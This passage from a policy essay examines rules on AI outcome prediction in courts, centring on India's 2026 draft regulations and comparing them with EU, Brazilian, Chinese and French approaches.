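At present the second situation is more likely. Alexander found hardly any prediction tools for the disputes that poor people have. Two of the closest examples, one that helps clear criminal records in Philadelphia and one for child support appeals in Pennsylvania, apply fixed rules rather than make predictions. Developers have little reason to build a tool for tenants who can't pay for it, and the records they would need are scattered across badly organised state courts. Large law firms and legal publishers have their own data and charge high fees for access.

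Paying for a tool doesn't guarantee good information. Alexander cites a study that used several legal research products to count one Texas judge's rulings of a certain type in patent cases. The counts ranged from nine to 32. A person with one case would have no way to notice such errors, while a company with a thousand cases could compare the product's forecasts with its own results.

A person's past can also worsen their forecast. In one of Alexander's examples, a tenant fighting eviction has an old criminal conviction. The conviction may reduce her chance of winning, so the forecast could be accurate, but a lawyer who relied on it might turn her away before noticing how strong the rest of her case is. The tenant would then face the landlord alone, with an even lower chance. A tool that learns from which lawyer took each case has a related problem. A lawyer's high success rate may only show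 that she picks strong cases, so a good claim without such a lawyer would look weak.

Repeat litigants can also use better information in ways that benefit everyone. After Athos grouped similar appeals, Brazil's federal government dropped many that it would probably have lost, and the rate of decisions against it fell by about 14%. The people on the other side presumably got their money sooner. But courts should not assume that a landlord or lender would use a forecast to drop weak cases.

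A court could reduce the imbalance by publishing its own forecasts for free, with their error rates, so that both sides see the same one. An insurer could still buy another forecast, but the passenger would at least know that 25,000 rupees was a poor offer.

### People without a phone, and a cheaper kind of court

A free forecast helps only people who can get it and understand it. Some Brazilian courts have tried to reach the public through applications people already use. During the pandemic, the authorities refused many people emergency payments over missing documents, so the federal court in Espírito Santo launched Fale com a Ju ("Talk to Ju"), a WhatsApp assistant that explained who qualified. Another assistant, Justa, answers questions about procedure and the progress of a case at any hour. Both can help without predicting a verdict. Ferrari and colleagues credit Fale com a Ju with preventing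 unnecessary claims, but they give no figures, and a WhatsApp assistant leaves out people who have no phone or cannot read.

India could instead deliver forecasts through its Tele-Law scheme, which gives people free advice before they go to court. An adviser could read the forecast to a farmer in his own language, ask whether he had any evidence that the system didn't have, and explain that a 40% chance of winning doesn't mean the court will reject his case. This would cost more than an app, but it would also catch some errors in the input before they affected anyone.

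Even with equal access, forecasting could leave poor people with a lower standard of justice. Justice Bagchi's proposal covers cheque cases and recovery suits, in which a lender or supplier often faces someone without much money. It would also apply to large companies, but their lawyers can find a disputed point of law that takes a case out of the routine list, while a shopkeeper who represents herself may not know that she can ask for the same. After a few years, full hearings might go mostly to people with lawyers.

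The present system already serves poor people worse, since many of them get no hearing for ten years. A quick decision with a forecast may well be better, particularly for a worker or small supplier who is owed money. To check whether quick decisions were becoming a second-class service, courts could count how often cases moved from the routine list to a full hearing and how often the result then differed from the forecast, with separate counts for people with and without lawyers. If people without lawyers hardly ever got a full hearing but won as often as people with lawyers when they did, the court would be keeping too many of them on the routine list.

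## What do current rules allow courts to do?

No national rule yet stops an Indian judge from consulting an AI forecast before a cheque hearing, but some High Courts have made their own rules. Kerala's, from July 2025, let district judges use AI for administrative work and research but not for final decisions, according to National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026). On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court's AI committee published draft regulations that would cover every court and tribunal in the country. The full text accompanies the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), which moved the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July.

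### Where India's draft bans prediction

The ban on outcome prediction is part of a rule that promotes AI. Under regulation 16(1), every court "shall actively seek opportunities" to use AI that reduces delay or improves access to justice, and anyone who refuses a tool must record the reasons. Under a proviso (a clause that limits the rule before it), AI assisting a court may not replace humans in making decisions and "shall not be deployed for dispute-outcome prediction".

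The draft does not define that phrase. The regulations apply only to the work of courts, so an insurer could still buy forecasts before deciding what to offer an injured bus passenger. But the proviso would probably stop a court from publishing free forecasts for both sides.

Regulation 19 lists what courts may do with written approval and human supervision, including docket prioritisation (choosing which cases to hear first), precedent search, document summaries, transcription, translation and backlog monitoring. Software can put the oldest cases first without predicting anything, but putting the likeliest winners first requires forecasting outcomes, so the proviso would presumably rule that out. Precedent search is harder to separate from prediction. If a judge asks for the ten cases most like Meena Joshi's and nine of them ended in conviction, the judge learns much the same thing as from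 a forecast of a 90% chance of conviction, even though the software has made no forecast.

Regulation 20 sets out the prohibitions that no authority may relax. Courts may not reach a judgment by algorithm alone, use risk scores for any purpose, including bail, or use AI to predict how parties, witnesses or lawyers will behave. The last two prohibitions do not cover a forecast of a verdict, because it predicts what the court will do. Whether they cover a forecast of a bail decision is less clear, since regulation 20 names "evaluation of bail eligibility" as an example of risk scoring, but the draft defines a risk score as an estimate of a person's future behaviour.

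Regulation 20 also bans any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" system that may materially affect someone's rights. To count as explainable, a system must be able to explain the reasoning, factors and weightings behind its output in terms a litigant can understand. An LLM can write such an explanation in seconds, but the explanation may not be true. If courts required true explanations, few current LLMs would qualify for any serious task.

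For adjudication and sentencing, the same regulation requires a human in the loop and makes any AI output "advisory only". This implies that judges will sometimes receive AI output on the questions they have to decide, and regulation 26 tasks a committee with developing tools "to assist in adjudication". A court could therefore approve software that advises the judge that the supplier demanded payment in time and that Joshi has no defence, as long as it doesn't also give her a 94% chance of conviction. That advice could influence the judge at least as much as the number, because it comes with reasons. The draft's main weakness on prediction seems to be that its ban depends on the form of the output, which makes it easy to get around.

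### Could a Chief Justice lift the ban?

Regulation 56 allows "the Chief Justice" to relax or modify any provision for a particular court, system or set of circumstances, if the reasons are given in writing. This power does not apply to regulation 20, and a relaxation must not violate "the general principles laid down in Chapter II", the chapter that contains the ban on prediction.

On one reading, the ban is itself one of those principles, so lifting it would by definition violate Chapter II. The wording gives this reading some support. Chapter II is titled "General Principles", and regulation 17 refers to "the other general principles set out in this Chapter", which suggests that every regulation in the chapter is a general principle.

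On the other reading, the principles are the chapter's broad commitments, such as human primacy, fairness and transparency, and the ban is only an exception to the presumption in favour of AI. A Chief Justice could then allow forecasts in money-recovery suits, as long as the judge still made the decision. If the drafters had wanted to protect all of Chapter II from relaxation, they could have listed it beside regulation 20.

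The first reading seems better, because the most obvious way to violate a chapter is to allow what it forbids. But a court could reasonably decide the other way, and the drafters could remove the doubt by moving the ban into regulation 20.

Other gaps also weaken the ban. The draft doesn't specify whether regulation 56 lets only the Chief Justice of India relax a rule, or also the Chief Justice of each High Court. Whoever relaxes a rule only has to inform the new national supervisory body within two weeks afterwards. National Law University, Jodhpur recommends consulting that body first when a relaxation concerns high-risk AI, personal liberty or fundamental rights. The body can also issue "clarifications", which could define dispute-outcome prediction so narrowly that the ban would cover little.

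Regulation 52 lets a person harmed by a prohibited use complain to the court that used the system, but only for breaches of regulation 20, which does not contain the ban on forecasts. If a judge convicted Joshi after reading a forecast, she would have to appeal in the ordinary way or argue that the system was also opaque. The Jodhpur recommendations would extend the remedy to every breach and send complaints to a higher court, so that no court would rule on a complaint about its own software.

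Courts could probably still test forecasts. Regulation 36 provides for trials in an isolated environment before a tool goes into use, and the ban covers only deployment. A court could run a system on new filings, keep the forecasts sealed and compare them with the judgments later. It could not run a live trial like the one in Dane County, because the draft forbids using test outputs in any real decision.

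### A committee member's proposal

Justice Bagchi belongs to the three-judge committee that released the draft, as LiveLaw (2026) reported. Five months later he proposed giving judges a predicted verdict before argument. Regulation 16(1) would forbid this practice.

His other proposals also conflict with the draft. A divorce court without a judge would break the absolute rule against judgments made by algorithm alone, and no Chief Justice could make an exception, even though a divorce that both spouses want is the least contested matter on his list. His plan to have software handle early-hearing requests is closer to what the draft allows, since regulation 19 permits AI to help with scheduling. But a nominated officer would have to supervise the software and, under regulation 40, could reject any of its recommendations.

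Justice Bagchi may have been arguing for a change to the draft. He may also regard a forecast shown to a judge as advice, which regulation 20 allows. That reading is weak, because a specific ban on outcome prediction should prevail over a general permission for advisory output.

### What lawyers want changed

The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association represents the lawyers who are entitled to file cases in that court. In comments to the committee in July 2026, it asked for AI to be introduced in phases and kept out of functions that directly affect litigants until safeguards exist. It pointed out that the draft requires AI to be explainable, while regulation 7 allows opaque systems under "heightened scrutiny". The Association would ban opaque systems from high-risk work. It also warned that judges and staff with heavy workloads may defer to the software.

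Its most useful point for overloaded courts is that the timing of a hearing can decide a case, yet the draft treats scheduling as administration and regulates it lightly. The Association therefore wants limits on AI in administrative work that materially affects results. Eklavya Dwivedi, an advocate quoted in Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026), is more optimistic. The Chief Justice decides which judges hear which Supreme Court cases, a power that critics consider unchecked, and Dwivedi thinks AI could make the process more transparent. He adds that software can only use what lawyers write in their pleadings, which are often slanted, and suggests making parties pay costs for inaccurate ones.

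The Association, however, opposed Regulation 43, which would require lawyers to declare when they have used AI to prepare a document. According to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*, the Association called the requirement unjustified and said that it could prejudice litigants or influence the judge. It proposed that lawyers instead certify that they have personally verified every citation. A fair reason to treat lawyers and judges differently is that the opposing party can check a lawyer's citations whoever wrote them, but nobody can respond to a forecast that only the judge has seen.

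The Jodhpur recommendations propose a clearer ban on forecasting liability and legal findings, but would expressly allow software that models delays and hearing schedules. This distinction is sensible because a forecast that a land case will take four years helps a court plan without suggesting who should win.

The rules were still in draft in late November 2026. Jagran described them as draft rules that month, as did Chandrachud in a speech. Justice P. S. Narasimha, who chairs the committee, had promised the Association in July that the judges would discuss its comments in the following weeks.

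A final version would take effect at different times in different courts, because regulation 1 lets the Chief Justice of each High Court choose the starting date for that court and the courts below it, where most of the backlog is. The Jodhpur recommendations would set a limit of 24 months. The Association doubts that the Supreme Court can bind the High Courts. It argues that article 145 of the constitution lets the Supreme Court make rules for its own procedure, while the High Courts have their own rule-making powers. If that is right, each High Court could adopt or ignore the regulations, and a forecast could be lawful in one state and forbidden in another.

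### Chandrachud's five tests

On 28 November 2026 Chandrachud, the former Chief Justice, offered a simpler standard. Jha, in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, lists five tests for any AI tool in a courtroom:

1. Humans keep control of judicial decisions.
2. Nobody uses AI probability scores in matters of personal liberty.
3. Courts tell litigants whenever they use AI in a case.
4. The technology reaches people without digital access.
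5. Secure systems and databases under Indian control protect court data.

Chandrachud said that a tool that fails any of them does not deserve a place in court.

The second test rules out forecasts for only some of the cases on Justice Bagchi's list. A cheque case can end in prison, so a tool that gives a 94% chance of conviction is producing a probability score in a matter of liberty and fails the test. Land compensation and debt recovery do not put anyone's liberty at risk, so a forecast in those cases could pass all five tests if the court disclosed it and kept the data secure. Chandrachud's standard is therefore more permissive than the draft, which bans forecasts in every kind of case.

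It also seems stricter than his earlier view. Thyagarajan, in *AI-based resolution of cheque bounce cases is feasible*, reported him as saying in December 2025 that AI could decide limited categories of dispute, including cheque cases, because they are numerous and transactional. A year later, Prokerala quoted him as saying, "A human being decides and signs." He may have changed his mind, or he may have meant all along that a judge would sign what the software decided, which is a weak form of human control.

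None of the five tests covers the tool's accuracy, so a system that forecast land cases no better than a coin toss could pass them all. The draft goes further by requiring a court to assess the risk of error and bias before it approves any system. But it sets no minimum accuracy, does not require courts to compare a system with the base rate, and makes testing in an isolated environment optional.

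### Europe's high-risk category

The European Union's AI Act (2024) does not ban outcome prediction in courts, but its Annex III lists as high-risk AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. This includes forecasts shown to judges and AI-drafted judgments. The category covers only courts and alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, so it does not include a lawyer's private forecast. The Act's recitals also exclude purely administrative tasks that do not affect justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments.

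Under the Act, a supplier of a high-risk system must use suitable and representative data, state the system's accuracy in its instructions, help users stay aware of automation bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. The court must tell the people concerned that it is using the system. If the court bases a decision against someone on the output, and the decision has legal effects, that person can ask for an explanation of the part the AI played.

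These duties would give Joshi notice and some explanation, but not necessarily the input, which contained the clerk's wrong date. The court receives the accuracy figure, and for this category the supplier checks its own compliance. A supplier could report a score measured on finished judgments, as in the Vichara study, although a regulator could object that such judgments do not represent undecided cases.

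The high-risk duties do not yet apply to outcome prediction by courts. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this and similar uses, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

The EU AI Act is less strict about software that runs after the judge has decided. A tool that detects when a decision departs from earlier patterns can fall outside the high-risk class if it does not profile people and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper review. This gives European courts a reason to have judges decide before they see the comparison.

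### Brazil and China

Brazil's National Council of Justice regulates court AI through Resolution 615 of 2025, which also divides uses by risk. One high-risk use is concluding how a legal rule or precedent applies to particular facts, including the amount of damages. This definition works better than the Indian ban because it covers both predicted verdicts and reasoned opinions. Courts may use high-risk systems if they audit and monitor them and assess their impact.

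Grouping and classifying cases, as systems such as Athos do, is low-risk. Software that helps a judge write is also low-risk, but only if the judge supervises it, settles the final version and gives the instructions, especially on the merits. It no longer qualifies if it proposes the result before the judge has decided, which matters for judges who might otherwise start from a forecast.

The resolution bans some predictions outright. Courts may not justify a decision by predicting crime or reoffending from people's personality or behaviour, or base labour rulings on predictions from personal profiles. They also may not rank people by behaviour or social situation to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are.

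Brazil's rules are weak on disclosure. A judge who drafts a decision with generative AI may choose whether to mention it there, although the court's internal system must record the use automatically. A defendant could therefore be unaware that a chatbot was used, as the defence was in the Chubut robbery case, but there would at least be a record that an appeal court could request.

China's Supreme People's Court encourages much of what India's draft would forbid. Its December 2022 opinion on the judicial use of AI supports software that recommends similar cases, assists with rulings in every type of case, helps generate legal documents and helps people estimate the likely result of a lawsuit. Under the opinion, AI may not replace a judge, however advanced the technology becomes, and its results serve only as a reference.

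That protection is limited because the opinion allows AI results to inform the supervision of judges as well as their rulings, and supports warnings when a judgment deviates from the usual pattern. Users have the right to refuse AI assistance and to stop using it at any time, but this does little to protect a judge whose supervisor receives an alert about each departure, as happens with FaXin.

### The French ban on profiling judges

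France protects judges from prediction more than it protects parties. Article 33 of its March 2019 justice reform law bans reusing the identity of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. A breach is punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. The Constitutional Council upheld the rule that month, accepting that profiles of individual judges could lead to pressure on them or encourage parties to seek out a favourable court.

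The ban does not cover forecasts that leave out the judge's name. In 2020 a government decree authorised the justice ministry to develop DataJust, an algorithm for estimating injury compensation from past judgments. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the decree in December 2021, but the ministry abandoned the project soon afterwards.

Leaving out the judge probably reduces accuracy only slightly in ordinary cases, since judges' records added little to the American civil forecasts by Lera and colleagues. The greater loss is to research. Read literally, the French rule would make it a crime to use the names in published judgments to compare lenient judges with strict ones, a comparison Kleinberg and colleagues made in New York. The public would find it harder to discover that two judges treat the same kind of case differently.

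India's draft has no equivalent. Regulation 20 forbids AI that predicts the conduct of parties, accused persons, witnesses and lawyers, but not that of judges. It also forbids continuous monitoring of judicial officers, which would probably rule out alerts like FaXin's inside a court, but a company outside the courts could still sell profiles of named Indian judges.

### The five uses under each set of rules

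UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published guidelines for AI in courts in December 2025. They contain fifteen principles, including proportionality, accuracy, auditability, human oversight and the ability to contest a result. The guidelines are not binding, so each country decides how its courts may use prediction, though a decision made without a judge would be hard to reconcile with the principle of human oversight. They may be most useful to courts that have no AI rules of their own. In a UNESCO survey of judges, lawyers and court staff in 96 countries, 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% said that their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training.

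The table shows how the other rules apply to the five uses. The European column covers France, but France also bans profiling named judges in all five uses.

| Use of prediction | India's draft | European Union | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to parties | Open for private tools | Open | Open for private tools | Encouraged |
| Ordering the queue | Allowed with approval, but not by predicted outcome | Open if purely administrative | Allowed as low-risk | Encouraged |
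| Forecast for the judge | Forbidden | Allowed as high-risk | Allowed as high-risk | Encouraged, for reference only |
| Draft decision | Possible with specific approval | Allowed as high-risk | Low-risk if the judge directs it | Encouraged, for reference only |
| Decision without a judge | Forbidden without exception | Left largely to other laws | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The European entry in the last row reflects a gap in the AI Act. A recital states that the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity", but recitals are not binding on their own, and no article reserves judgments for human judges. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but national law can create exceptions.

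India's entries for the third and fourth uses are inconsistent. Its draft would stop a judge from seeing a one-line forecast in a land case, yet regulation 19(2) would let a court approve software that writes the whole judgment for the judge to check, including the amount the landowner receives.
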